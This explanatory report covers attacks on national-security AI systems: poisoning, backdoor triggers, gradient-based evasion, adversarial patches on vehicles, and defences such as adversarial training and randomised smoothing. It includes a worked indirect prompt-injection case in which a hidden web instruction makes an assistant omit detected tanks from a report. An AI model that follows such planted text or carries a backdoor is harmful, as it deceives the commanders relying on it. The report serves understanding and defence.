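# Adversarial manipulation and cyberattacks on AI systems used in national security

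## What counts as an attack on a military AI system, and what does the attacker need?

An adversarial attack on an AI system is a deliberate attempt to make it give a wrong output, stop it working, or extract secrets from it. Armed forces and intelligence agencies use AI to find targets, sift intelligence, defend networks and run offices, so other armed forces and intelligence agencies have a motive to attack it. Some attacks are ordinary hacking. Others exploit a weakness specific to machine learning. The system's behaviour depends on data that an enemy can often reach, such as the examples it learned from or the scene in front of its camera.

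### Four kinds of system in use

Much of the public detail concerns the Pentagon (the US Department of Defense, which the executive branch has called the Department of War since September 2025). Its Maven programme began in April 2017 to apply machine learning to drone footage, and it remains the obvious example of target recognition. Target recognition software picks out objects of military interest in imagery, on an analyst's screen or aboard the drone itself. Maven's vision models were trained on millions of labelled images. According to Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system*, they put yellow boxes around possible targets, while blue outlines mark friendly forces and no-strike zones.

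Palantir, an American software company, built the Maven Smart System around those models. The government owns the system, which is a decision-support system, meaning software that combines many sources to give commanders or analysts assessments or recommendations. Terrill (2026) reports in *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* that the sources include intelligence reports, drone video, satellite imagery and maps. Defense officials say that the system goes through about 6 million pages of text a day, and that they used it to identify and bomb more than 2,000 distinct targets in Iran in the first 96 hours of Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign of 2026. The officials' target figure does not come with a count of mistakes.

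GenAI.mil is the Pentagon's platform for language models, the technology behind chatbots. It opened on 9 December 2025 with Google's Gemini as its first model. Vincent (2026) reported in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* that OpenAI's ChatGPT and Starshield AI's Grok joined on 31 August 2026. The Pentagon has cleared all three for Impact Level 5, its highest cloud authorisation for sensitive unclassified data. Anthropic's Claude was also due to join, until the company and the Pentagon fell out over contract terms on mass surveillance and lethal autonomous weapons.

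By the end of August, more than 1.7 million people out of a workforce of over 3 million had used GenAI.mil, according to the Department of War's release on Grok. Three weeks later, Graham (2026) reported a top official's figure of more than 2 million users in a single week, which is higher than the earlier total for nine months. Either use jumped when ChatGPT arrived or the two figures measure different things.

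Users of GenAI.mil can also build agents, which are language models that can act through tools, such as searching files, sending messages or running code. In April 2026, DefenseScoop (2026) quoted an official who put the number of agents at 100,000 after two weeks. In June, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office put it at "hundreds of thousands" in a notice (CDAO, 2026). The highest figure, more than half a million, comes from Defense One's *How to scale agents across defense and national security agencies*, a page sponsored by Google, which has a product to sell. All of these totals will include agents that someone tried once and forgot.

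The US Army also uses machine learning to defend the networks that these systems run on. Its monitoring platform, Panoptic Junction, detects malicious activity with a success rate of roughly 90 per cent, according to an Army official cited in The Vanguard USA's *Army Cyber Command maps a cyber protection team of AI agents*. Army Cyber Command has been developing AI agents to work on its networks since April 2026. Its commander, Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, says that a human still checks everything the agents do and that the command decides task by task what to let them do alone, according to MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks* (2026).

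### Where each attack strikes

Imagine a classifier for drone imagery. It takes an image $x$ and returns a label: tank, truck, bus, or nothing of interest. To build it, engineers collect a dataset $D$ of images with the correct label $y$ attached to each. A training algorithm then adjusts the model weights $\theta$, the learned numbers that determine the model's behaviour, until the total penalty $L$ for wrong answers on the dataset is as small as the algorithm can make it:

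$$\theta = \arg\min_{\theta'} \sum_{(x,y)\in D} L\big(f_{\theta'}(x),\, y\big)$$

After training, the engineers normally freeze the weights, and in use the drone computes $f_\theta(x)$ for each new image. Whatever rule it uses to recognize a tank is in the weights and was learned from $D$, not written by a person.

An attacker can therefore target the dataset, the weights, the training code or the incoming image. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) as AI 100-2, is the standard taxonomy of these attacks. It covers predictive AI, such as the classifier, separately from generative AI, such as a chatbot. Within each type, it sorts attacks by the stage when they happen and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge.

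In data poisoning, the attacker inserts or alters examples in $D$ during training so that the model learns something the attacker wants. For the drone classifier, the attacker might label pictures of one side's tanks "truck". An attacker with no control over the labels can still try to choose or alter the pictures. NIST calls it model poisoning when somebody changes $\theta$ directly, as a supplier could before delivery.

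Both routes can plant a backdoor (also called a trojan), which is hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. If the trigger is a certain mark on a turret, for example, the classifier labels tanks correctly throughout testing but labels any tank with the mark as a bus. An attacker who works through the data must first plant the association in the training data and later, perhaps years later, paint the mark on a real tank. Vassilev and colleagues say backdoors are the only attacks in the literature that require control of both the training data and the inputs the model receives in use.

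Once the model is in service, an attacker can change the input $x$ without changing the model, which is called an evasion attack. One version is the adversarial patch, a printed or painted pattern computed to make a vision model miss or misidentify an object. In other attacks at this stage, the attacker only needs to send the model inputs and read its outputs. With enough queries, an attacker may be able to reconstruct some of the training data, find out whether a particular image was in it, or train a working copy of the model, which NIST lists as model extraction.

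Language models give the attacker a route that the classifier alone does not. Suppose an assistant writes the daily report from the classifier's detections, intercepted messages and web pages, and one of those pages contains a hidden instruction to leave out vehicles near a certain bridge. If the assistant follows the instruction, the report omits the tanks even though the classifier detected all of them. This attack is called indirect prompt injection, in which a language model reads and follows instructions hidden in a document, web page or message.

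The NIST taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues leaves out an important case, attacks on the platform that hosts a model, which it assigns to ordinary cybersecurity. An intruder who breaks into a server and copies the weights therefore falls outside it. That boundary is sensible for classifying research papers but matters little to an army, because an intruder who rewrites the weights $\theta$ on the server has done the same thing as the crooked supplier.

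### Goals, knowledge and access

Most discussion is about attackers who want the system to produce a wrong output, which NIST calls an integrity violation. With the drone classifier, the goal could be either to hide a tank or to make a bus look like one. An attacker may instead want to make the system unavailable. Poisoned data can degrade a classifier so badly that analysts switch it off, and some inputs are designed to make a model use so much time or energy that other users have to wait.

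The remaining goal is to steal secrets. An enemy would like to learn from the classifier which of its vehicles the other side has photographed, or to obtain the model itself. Assistants hold more secrets than the classifier does. MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy* reports a hypothetical case from Garrett Lee, a sales executive at the technology company Broadcom, in which an AI system has maintenance schedules, supply data, equipment readiness figures and deployment plans, each properly protected. Someone asks which units will have readiness problems over the next 60 days, and the system infers an assessment of military weaknesses that no single document contained. Lee sells security products and so has an interest in describing such risks, but his reasoning is sound, and an enemy with a stolen login could ask the same question.

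An attacker's options depend heavily on how much they know about the model. An attacker with white-box access knows the model's inner workings and can calculate which change to an image will do the most damage. With black-box access, they can only send inputs and see outputs. Many realistic cases fall between the two, such as when the attacker knows the model's design but not its weights.

Attackers can also learn more about a model they initially know little about. Model extraction gives them a copy on which to develop an evasion attack in private before trying it on the original. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (Wang and Luan, 2026) organises its survey around such links between attacks on data and attacks on models. It cites work in which poisoning made it easier to tell what was in the training data, but also a result in which a backdoor made a model harder to copy. An enemy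 in the field can't normally query a military classifier, but can test it crudely by driving a decoy down the road and seeing whether anyone shoots at it.

Access is the practical question, because it decides which attacks are open at all.

| Route | What the attacker needs | What it allows against the drone classifier and its assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor's view | A vehicle, some paint or printed material | Evasion attacks; showing the trigger of a backdoor |
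| Open web | The ability to publish pictures or text | Data poisoning, if the builders collect from the web; indirect prompt injection |
| Contractor | A place in the AI supply chain | False labels, altered weights or training code, backdoors |
| Network | A way into the servers | Theft or alteration of the weights; large numbers of queries |
| Insider | A person with a login and some trust | Potentially any of these, often with white-box knowledge |

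The AI supply chain is the set of datasets, base models, software, hardware and contractors used to build an AI system, and Maven's is long. A single contractor, ECS, says in ExecutiveBiz's *ECS' John Heneghan on Supporting NGA's Maven Program* that it has delivered 1,500 models to the programme and validated 2,000. Despite its security clearance, GenAI.mil also draws on the open web. CDAO's launch notice, *The War Department Unleashes AI on New GenAI.mil Platform* (2025), presents Gemini's grounding in Google Search as a way to reduce false answers. It may well do that, but it also gives strangers a way to put text in front of the model.

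Insider access has also widened. Until October 2026, only certain Marine Corps commands could use the Maven Smart System, over a classified network. Terrill reports that the new licence covers every command in the service, including the reserves, on any network the user is authorised to access.

### Attack, error and misuse

Suppose the classifier labels a bus as a tank. This is an ordinary error if, for example, its training data included no snow-covered buses, and Vassilev and colleagues explicitly exclude such errors from their subject. It is an attack if an enemy put a pattern on the roof to produce the label. It is misuse by the system's own side if the operators had lowered the confidence threshold to get more targets, or were picking strikes with a tool meant for counting traffic.

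NIST has a category called misuse as well, but a narrower one: a person gets round the restrictions that a developer has placed on a generative model. A soldier who coaxes a chatbot past its restrictions fits that category. A soldier who believes everything the chatbot writes does not. Agents that stray from their orders with no enemy involved belong with error here, however alarming the result. (Eubank says that none of the Army's have strayed so far.)

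The distinction has consequences for testing. An ordinary test estimates the average error over $P$, the range of images the drone usually meets. An attacker looks for the worst image in $S$, the set of scenes they are able to arrange:

$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{x\sim P}\big[\text{error}(x)\big]}_{\text{ordinary accuracy test}} \qquad\text{versus}\qquad \underbrace{\max_{x\in S}\ \text{error}(x)}_{\text{what the attacker looks for}}$$

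A classifier that errs on one image in a hundred on average may err every time on a scene built to fool it. Likewise, if Panoptic Junction's 90 per cent is an average over past intrusions, it is weak evidence of how well the detector would catch an intruder who has studied it and is aiming for the 10 per cent it misses.

In the field, the three causes can be very hard to tell apart because they all produce the same box on the screen.

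### What is different in national security

Companies also face adversarial attacks, but a military system has an opponent with a state's budget and no need for quick results. An intelligence service can plant poisoned images or place a contractor in peacetime and then wait. The opponent also has some control over the images available for training. Overhead images of an enemy's newest missile launcher are scarce, and the enemy decides when to bring the launcher out and what to cover it with. When developers have only a few genuine images, each false one has a larger effect on what the system learns.

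An attacker can also gain white-box access by capturing a system that carries the model. Vassilev and colleagues describe white-box attacks as resting on very strong assumptions, and justify studying them mainly as a test against the worst case. A company that keeps its model in a guarded data centre can reasonably consider that case unlikely. But drones get shot down, and if the weights are aboard and their protection fails, the enemy has white-box access to every other drone that runs the same model.

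A classified network keeps the enemy from querying a model, but it also keeps out the independent researchers who find many of the flaws in commercial models. Restricted access protects GenAI.mil less, because its models are government versions of products that anyone can use. An attacker can practice on the public version, though the same attack may not work on the government one.

Vassilev and colleagues point out that the machine-learning methods in wide use have no security proofs comparable to those in modern encryption, where designers can often prove that a method is secure under stated conditions. Most defences are therefore used because they have seemed to work, and a new attack may defeat them.

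Finally, errors in these systems can kill people. Shaza Arif, writing in December 2025 for The Forge, a website of the Australian Department of Defence, lists misdirected strikes and attacks on friendly forces among the possible results, and worries about escalation "not by intent but by maliciously injected error". She reports no actual case. The usual safeguard is to have a human check the system's output, but Arif observes that this sacrifices some of the speed for which the military bought the system. Tom's Hardware relays an admiral's statement that Maven can generate 1,000 targeting recommendations an hour, and a report that one Army corps now does with about 20 people what once took a cell of 2,000. If those 20 people had to review recommendations at that full rate, each would have 72 seconds per target to notice anything wrong.

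## How can a small change to an input make a model give the wrong answer?

An evasion attack on the drone classifier starts from a picture that the model gets right, such as a tank labelled "tank". The attacker then looks for a nearly identical picture that the model gets wrong, which researchers call an adversarial example. "Nearly identical" needs a definition, and the usual one is a limit $\varepsilon$ on how far any single pixel may move. If $\delta$ is the change and $L$ is again the penalty for wrong answers, the attacker's problem is

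$$\max_{\delta}\ L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad |\delta_i|\le\varepsilon\ \text{ for every pixel } i$$

To train the model, the engineers adjusted its weights to lower the penalty on a fixed set of images. The attacker leaves the weights alone and adjusts the image to raise the penalty. Both use gradients. The attacker's gradient, $\nabla_x L$, lists how fast the penalty rises as each pixel gets brighter.

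Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, found a very cheap approximate solution. They treated the penalty as a straight-line function of the pixels close to $x$. On that assumption the best move is to push every pixel all the way to its limit, in whichever direction raises the penalty:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon\cdot\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L)$$

They called this the fast gradient sign method, and it needs only one gradient calculation. When each pixel could change by up to 0.25 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, one of their neural networks misread 89.4 per cent of the altered handwritten digits, with an average confidence of 97.6 per cent in its wrong answers. That is a large change, although people can still read the digits easily. A much smaller shift, about the smallest step that an ordinary image file can record, was enough to change the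 label of a colour photograph in their demonstration.

The penalty of a real network curves, so one long step may go in a poor direction. The iterated form, which *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) credits to Kurakin and colleagues, takes short steps of size $\alpha$ and recalculates the gradient after each one:

$$x_{t+1} = \mathrm{clip}_{x,\varepsilon}\big(x_t + \alpha\cdot\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(f_\theta(x_t),y))\big)$$

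The clip operation keeps every pixel within $\varepsilon$ of its original value. *Auto-ART* (2026), a framework for testing models, has typical default settings, with $\varepsilon$ set to 8/255 and 100 steps of 2/255 each. Brightness in an ordinary image file runs from 0 to 255, so no pixel changes by more than about 3 per cent of the range. Four steps are enough to reach the limit, and the other 96 refine the direction of the change.

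### Why many tiny changes add up

Suppose the classifier were as simple as possible: it multiplies each pixel by a weight, adds up the results and answers "tank" if the total is above zero. The image has 10,000 pixels, the weights have an average absolute size of 0.01, and this tank scores 1.5. The attacker shifts every pixel by 0.02, darkening those with positive weights and brightening those with negative ones. Every shift lowers the score a little, and together they lower it by

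$$10{,}000 \times 0.01 \times 0.02 = 2.0$$

The score falls from 1.5 to −0.5, so the model no longer classifies the image as a tank, though no pixel changed by more than about five brightness levels out of 255. Goodfellow and colleagues show that if each of $n$ inputs can change by at most $\varepsilon$, and the weights have average magnitude $m$, the score can change by $\varepsilon m n$. The total effect therefore grows with $n$ even though the limit on each pixel stays the same.

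Random noise of the same size has almost no effect because the changes it makes to the score cancel out. If every weight in the example is exactly 0.01 in size and each pixel moves up or down by 0.02 at random, the score typically moves by about 0.02, a hundredth of what the attacker achieves. So a classifier that handles grainy images well may still fail on a computed pattern no stronger than the grain.

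Researchers dispute how far this explanation applies to deep networks, which are more complex than a single weighted sum. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that networks are vulnerable because they behave largely linearly. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested that claim. Many networks compute functions made of linear pieces joined together, and the researchers could calculate exactly where the joins fall along a line through an image. The linear explanation predicts that an image and its adversarial version lie on the same piece. The researchers found that the two lie on different pieces, and that there were more joins in the attack direction than in a random one. The paper concludes that this falsifies the assumption behind the linear explanation. The effects of small changes probably still add up in a weaker form, since the output can keep rising across many pieces,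 but the linear explanation is only an approximation.

### Attacking a model that the attacker does not have

Calculating the gradient takes white-box access. An attacker with black-box access can estimate it instead, by nudging one pixel up and down by a small amount $h$ and comparing the outputs:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i}\approx\frac{L(x+h e_i)-L(x-h e_i)}{2h}$$

Here $e_i$ means "pixel $i$ only". *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2020) describes an attack called ZOO that estimates the gradient coordinate by coordinate in this way. Estimating one gradient for the example's 10,000 pixels takes 20,000 queries, and the iterated attack needs a new gradient at every step, so a practical attacker has to find a way to use fewer queries. The estimate also requires numerical scores, because changing one pixel rarely changes the label. A service owner who checks the logs should also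 notice 20,000 nearly identical pictures.

An attacker can also craft the input without querying the target. They train or download a substitute model, run a white-box attack on it, and try the result on the real target. This can work because models trained for similar tasks come to depend on similar patterns. Goodfellow and colleagues tested this with two handwriting-recognition networks, one ordinary and one hardened against attack. Examples built on the hardened network produced a 40.9 per cent error rate on the ordinary one, while examples built on the ordinary network produced a 19.6 per cent error rate on the hardened one.

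Transfer works better when the substitute model is more like the target. *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026) reports that direct transfer is less effective against commercial image-reading models than open ones, and attributes this to the larger gap between substitute and target. Transfer is still the obvious method for an enemy who can't query a military classifier. If the developers built the classifier from a published base model, the attacker can build the substitute from the same one.

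### Adversarial training

The most widely studied defence is to train on the attacks. For each batch of training images, the engineers run an attack against the current weights, then adjust the weights so that the model labels the altered images correctly. They repeat this throughout training, with fresh attacks each time, because the old examples stop being the worst ones once the weights have moved. *Robust and Stable Black Box Explanations* (2020) sets out the usual mathematical form, which puts the attacker's problem inside the engineers':

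$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\Delta}\ L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big]$$

$\Delta$ is the set of changes the engineers have decided to defend against. The procedure is slow because an inner attack of ten steps makes training take roughly ten times as much computation.

When Goodfellow and colleagues first trained a model on both ordinary and altered digits, weighted equally, its error rate on digits altered by the one-step attack fell from 89.4 to 17.9 per cent. Defending models that classify photographs has proved much harder. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, uses a fixed set of four strong attacks called AutoAttack to measure robust accuracy, the share of test images that a model still labels correctly under attack. Most RobustBench entries concern CIFAR-10, a collection of very small photographs in ten classes. ImageNet, which has larger photographs in a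 thousand classes, is closer to real use, and *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) gives the best result on it.

| Model | Test and pixel limit | Ordinary accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 94.78% | 0.00% |
| Adversarially trained, 2018 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| Best on the leaderboard, April 2026 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| Best on the leaderboard, July 2026 | ImageNet, 4/255 | 78.80% | 62.12% |

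This is real progress from zero, but the models remain vulnerable. The top model on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard used 300 million synthetic images in training and still misclassifies more than a quarter of the test images under attack. Its design dates from 2024, and Bunzel found nothing on the leaderboard from after that year.

Bunzel focuses on how much adversarial training reduces accuracy on ordinary inputs. He compared 186 adversarially trained models with undefended models of the same or a similar design, and found average losses of between 3.5 and 17.5 percentage points across four tests. About half the comparisons use a similar design because nobody had published a figure for the exact one. On ImageNet, where every match was exact, the average loss was 8.5 points. An air force using such a model would have to accept more mistakes on routine flights in exchange for protection during an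 attack.

The protection also covers only the changes in $\Delta$. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) tests attacks that may alter just a few pixels, but by any amount. On CIFAR-10, whose images have 1,024 pixels, changing 20 pixels brought one model, adversarially trained against faint changes across the whole image, below 10 per cent accuracy. A printed patch is also a large change in a small area, so scores like those in the table are a poor guide to how well a model resists one.

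### Why so many published defences failed

Many defences against these attacks have failed, but adversarial training is one that has held up. In late 2020, RobustBench listed four published defences with robust accuracy (accuracy under attack) between 0 and 1.35 per cent. Two of them had appeared at leading conferences. One of the four classified 93.79 per cent of ordinary images correctly, but only 0.26 per cent under attack.

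A common reason for such failures is that the defence hides the gradient without removing the wrong answers. For example, a filter might round every pixel to one of a few brightness levels before the classifier receives it. A tiny change to a pixel then has no effect unless it crosses a rounding boundary, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. The fast gradient sign method has no direction to follow, and the defence looks very effective in tests. But the misleading images still exist. An attacker who knows about the filter can calculate the gradient as if the rounding were absent, or build the example on a substitute model without the filter. If the defence adds random changes instead, the attacker can average the gradient over many of them. Researchers call an attack designed around a particular defence an adaptive attack.

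Engineers can also create this kind of false security by accident. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports results for CIFAR-10 models trained only on the one-step attack. With a limit of 4/255, robust accuracy was 61.58 per cent. With a limit of 8/255, the model had 84.89 per cent ordinary accuracy but 0.00 per cent under AutoAttack, because it had not learned to handle anything stronger than the one-step attack.

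Even AutoAttack can make a defence look stronger than it is. A method called MeanSparse, which damps small variations inside an already trained network, scored 75.28 per cent on it, enough to put it at the top of the CIFAR-10 table. An attack adapted to MeanSparse's extra component cut that to 73.10 per cent, a small drop that AutoAttack alone had missed, and RobustBench now ranks the method second. Bunzel's survey still gives the higher figure.

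RobustBench's maintainers praise adaptive attacks but call them "very time-consuming". They argue that a fixed set of attacks is accurate enough if the leaderboard restricts which kinds of model may enter, but an army can't impose that restriction on an enemy. A large gap between white-box and black-box results is at least an easy warning sign to look for, and *Auto-ART* includes it among its checks. A white-box attacker knows more about the model and should never do worse, so if the black-box attack does much better, the gradient is probably hidden.

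### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing offers a mathematical guarantee that no attack up to a stated size can change the model's answer. The copy of RobustBench's documentation on ecosyste.ms cites 2019 work by Cohen and colleagues as an example of "concrete provable guarantees".

The method wraps an existing classifier. Instead of classifying the picture once, the system makes many copies, adds fresh random noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every pixel of each copy, classifies them all and returns the most common label. Let $p_A$ be the probability that a noisy copy gets the leading label and $p_B$ the probability for the runner-up. The vote then can't change for any alteration of the picture smaller than

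$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big)$$

$\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve, so 0.99 becomes 2.33 and 0.01 becomes −2.33. The proof rests on a property of the noise: moving the picture by a distance $d$ can lower the leader's figure by at most $d/\sigma$ and raise the runner-up's by at most $d/\sigma$, however badly the underlying classifier behaves. The leader stays ahead until the two figures meet, and $R$ is the distance at which they could first do so. With $\sigma=0.5$, $p_A=0.99$ and $p_B=0.01$,

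$$R=0.25\times(2.326+2.326)\approx 1.16$$

This distance is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes, so it isn't directly comparable with the per-pixel limits above. On the 10,000-pixel image, the guarantee covers a change of about 0.012, or three brightness levels, in every pixel. The attack in the linear example changed each pixel by 0.02, a total distance of 2.0, so it falls outside the guarantee. Changing one pixel from black to white gives a distance of 1.0, which is within the guarantee, but changing two gives 1.41, which is outside it. Any patch big enough to print is therefore far outside the guarantee, as is a new coat of paint or a turn of the vehicle that changes most of the pixels.

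The theorem also guarantees only that small changes to the input won't change the answer, not that the answer is correct. If the vote labels a bus as a tank, the guarantee applies equally to that label. It also doesn't help if someone has corrupted the model or its training data so that the vote is wrong from the start.

The system also has to estimate the probabilities by sampling, which leaves a small chance that the guarantee is false. Sampling multiplies the computing needed for each picture, which is awkward aboard a drone. Noise of 0.5 is half the brightness range and hides fine detail. Engineers can train the classifier on noisy images to help it cope, but more noise raises $R$ only if $p_A$ stays high enough, and $p_A$ is likely to drop for small or distant vehicles.

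### Image-reading language models

GenAI.mil's users work with models related to public chatbots that can read pictures, and recent evidence about these models is worrying. In *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026) attacked public commercial models without using their weights. They took two unrelated photographs, a source and a target, and altered the source until five openly available substitute models represented it much like the target. They changed each pixel value by at most 16/255, about 6 per cent of the range. They then gave the altered picture to a commercial model and asked for a short description. They counted the attack as a success if another language model judged that this description and a description of the target had the same subject.

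In August 2026, researchers ran 1,000 pairs of pictures through each of five recent models. The attack success rate, meaning the share of attempts that produced the result the attacker wanted, was 61.4 per cent on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 75.6 per cent on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and 81.2 per cent on Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash. The pictures were everyday photographs, not reconnaissance images. The attacker also controlled the exact file that the model received, which an attacker can't do when the image comes from a camera pointed at a real scene.

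The attack works so well on other models partly because the researchers brightened, darkened and tinted copies of the altered picture during the calculation, and kept to changes that worked across all of them. This filters out patterns that depend on the quirks of one substitute model, since those are unlikely to work after a change in brightness or tint. When the researchers left this step out, average success on six slightly older commercial models fell from 85.5 to 67.5 per cent in a smaller test of 100 pairs.

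*Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) describes an attack guided by the target model's responses. In one example, GPT-5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6, all accessed through their ordinary web pages, describe an altered picture of a panda as a dog. In another, the attack was meant to turn a bird into a pair of scissors but only gave it some metallic or scissor-like features. The examples show that the attack can work through a normal public interface, but not how often it does.

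Attack success rates quickly go out of date, and later results may be higher or lower. *SGHA-Attack* (2026) cites a 2025 paper whose title claims an "over 90% success rate" against GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and o1, which were then OpenAI's strong models. That paper's method, M-Attack, averaged a 34.8 per cent success rate when Jia and colleagues ran it on six commercial models of 2026. Newer models may resist it better, or the two tests may have counted success differently. But Jia and colleagues' own attack averaged 75.0 per cent on the same models and images, so any resistance the newer models had to M-Attack gave them only limited protection against a different attack.

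Jia and colleagues also tested six filters that clean up a picture before the model receives it. On the six commercial models, again with 100 pairs each, JPEG compression lowered the attack's average success rate only from 85.5 to 80.3 per cent. The best filter, a learned one called DISCO, lowered it to 58.7 per cent. The researchers had not tailored the attack to any of these filters, and an attacker who knew which one was in use could account for it when computing the changes to the picture.

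## Do deception attacks work against sensors and weapons in the field?

An enemy who wants to fool a drone's camera can rarely edit the image file and has to change the scene instead. In most experiments, that means putting an adversarial patch on a vehicle. Printers can't reproduce every colour a screen can, so some of the pattern's colours are lost in printing. Sun and shade alter the colours further, haze washes them out, and the camera's software adjusts and compresses the image. The enemy also doesn't choose the height or angle from which the drone films. The drone captures many frames a second, and the model has another chance to recognise the vehicle in each one.

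### Designing a pattern that survives the camera

Distance is probably the hardest of these problems. Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, give an example in which each pixel covers 5.6 centimetres of ground, so a panel two metres wide spans about 36 pixels. Their patch is 256 dots wide, so each pixel blends a block about seven dots wide, and finer detail is lost before the image reaches the model. If the drone flies twice as high with the same camera, the panel spans only 18 pixels.

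Researchers allow for such losses by simulating them while they compute the patch. They look for the pattern $\delta$ that works best on average over many conditions:

$$\delta^\star=\arg\min_{\delta}\ \mathbb{E}_{x,\,t}\Big[c_\theta\big(t(x,\delta)\big)\Big]$$

$x$ is an aerial picture, and $t$ pastes the patch onto the vehicle at a randomly drawn angle, size, brightness and blur. $c_\theta$ is the detector's confidence that a vehicle is present. In each round, the computer draws a batch of pictures and conditions, calculates how each pixel of the patch affects the confidence, averages the results and adjusts the patch. Details that help at only one angle or in one light tend to cancel out. Athalye and colleagues formalised this method, called expectation over transformation, and also made a 3D-printed turtle that a vision model classified as a rifle.

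When designing a patch, attackers usually penalise colours that printers handle badly and abrupt changes between neighbouring dots. Shrestha and colleagues also printed and scanned a chart of 216 colours, then restricted the patch to the colours their printer had produced. This did not always weaken the attack. The restricted patch did better than one free to use a standard set of screen colours against three of six models of one type, and worse against two of four models of another.

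### Patches on cars seen from above

Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, tested patches first on screen and then on real cars. They had white-box access to their target, YOLOv3, an older but widely used detector that they had retrained on overhead pictures of cars. One patch was a sheet of about 1.2 by 0.8 metres for the roof. The other was three 3.2-metre strips laid on the ground around the car.

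They scored the detector by mean average precision, which rewards finding the cars and penalises false alarms. A perfect detector scores 100 per cent. These are the scores on screen, without simulated weather:

| Pattern | On the roof | Around the car |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.22% | 56.22% |
| Random | 20.01% | 27.28% |
| Computed | 5.98% | 7.46% |

The detector found almost nothing when the computed patterns were used, but covering the roof with a random pattern was enough to lower its score by 36 of the 50 points. Woo and Lee attribute the drop mainly to the computed patterns. Their other measure is better evidence for this, because the detector's confidence fell by 73 per cent with the computed roof patch and 29 per cent with the random one.

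In the physical test, researchers put printed patches on and around three cars. They filmed one site from about 40 metres up and another from a drone at about 60 metres. At the lower height, the roof sheet cut the detector's average confidence to between 20 and 34 per cent of its value without the sheet. The ground strips had reduced confidence most in digital tests, but outdoors confidence remained at 43 per cent of its original value in one test and 75 per cent in another. From the drone, results for the roof sheet included 21 per cent in shade and 75 per cent in sunlight.

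So a printed patch can greatly lower a detector's scores on images from a real camera, at least from these heights. The drop doesn't show how many cars the detector missed, because a car's score can fall a long way and still be high enough for the detector to report it. The outdoor test also compared the patch with a bare roof, so some of the effect may again come from covering the car with anything.

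Shrestha and colleagues compared each computed patch with a control of the same size and found much weaker effects. In simulation, neither of their two main patches beat its control by more than 2.6 percentage points against any of four object detectors. The patches did better against some segmentation models, which label every pixel instead of drawing boxes. The researchers detected no effect when they printed and photographed the patches. But the trial's results were consistent with a success rate of up to 13.3 per cent, and the simulation had predicted 12.1 per cent, so the printed patches may have had an effect that it missed.

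*FlyTrap* (2025) attacks drones at closer range, using a patterned umbrella against drones that follow a person by camera. If such a drone judges distance by the target's size in the image, it will fly closer when the pattern makes its tracker draw too small a box around the target. The researchers report drawing in real drones, including commercial models from DJI and HoverAir, close enough in some cases to capture them or cause a collision. That is good evidence that a physical pattern can steer a finished product, but a soldier would not want to draw an attack drone closer.

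*VFACamou* (2026) describes computer-generated camouflage clothing for soldiers, intended to fool both human observers and the detectors on drones. Its developers report lower detection rates on eight detectors. Similar patterns for whole vehicles have existed for several years. According to *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving (Review)* (2025), the first such method trained one neural network to imitate both a simulator and the target detector, then searched for the paint scheme with the lowest predicted detection score. The attacker therefore didn't need the detector's weights.

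### RAND's case against the threat

*Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues, 2022) examines whether an enemy could use such attacks in practice. Researchers at RAND, an American research organisation, carried out the study for the Pentagon. In their scenario, US forces search for a valuable enemy asset with cameras, radar and intercepted communications. AI sifts the data, and people review what it finds. The study covers only attempts to hide the asset and leaves decoys for later work.

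For the camera test, the researchers drove a Jeep around a remote property, filmed it from a drone at heights of up to 400 feet (about 120 metres), and tried patches against three detectors to which they had white-box access. On screen, the patches cut detection almost to zero. Outdoors, they stopped working once the drone rose above roughly 100 feet (30 metres). Some of the successes were also modest. In one example, the patches made two detectors report the Jeep as two objects instead of one, so an analyst would still know something was there. The detectors were also at a disadvantage because none had a category for Jeeps. One often labelled the Jeep a building, though all three located it in most frames without patches.

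Zhang and colleagues concluded from these results that hiding from distant surveillance aircraft might take patches at least as big as football fields. They also argued that video favours the defender. If a patch works on 99 per cent of frames, a camera running at 30 frames a second still detects the vehicle correctly once every 3.3 seconds, which is enough for software to follow it.

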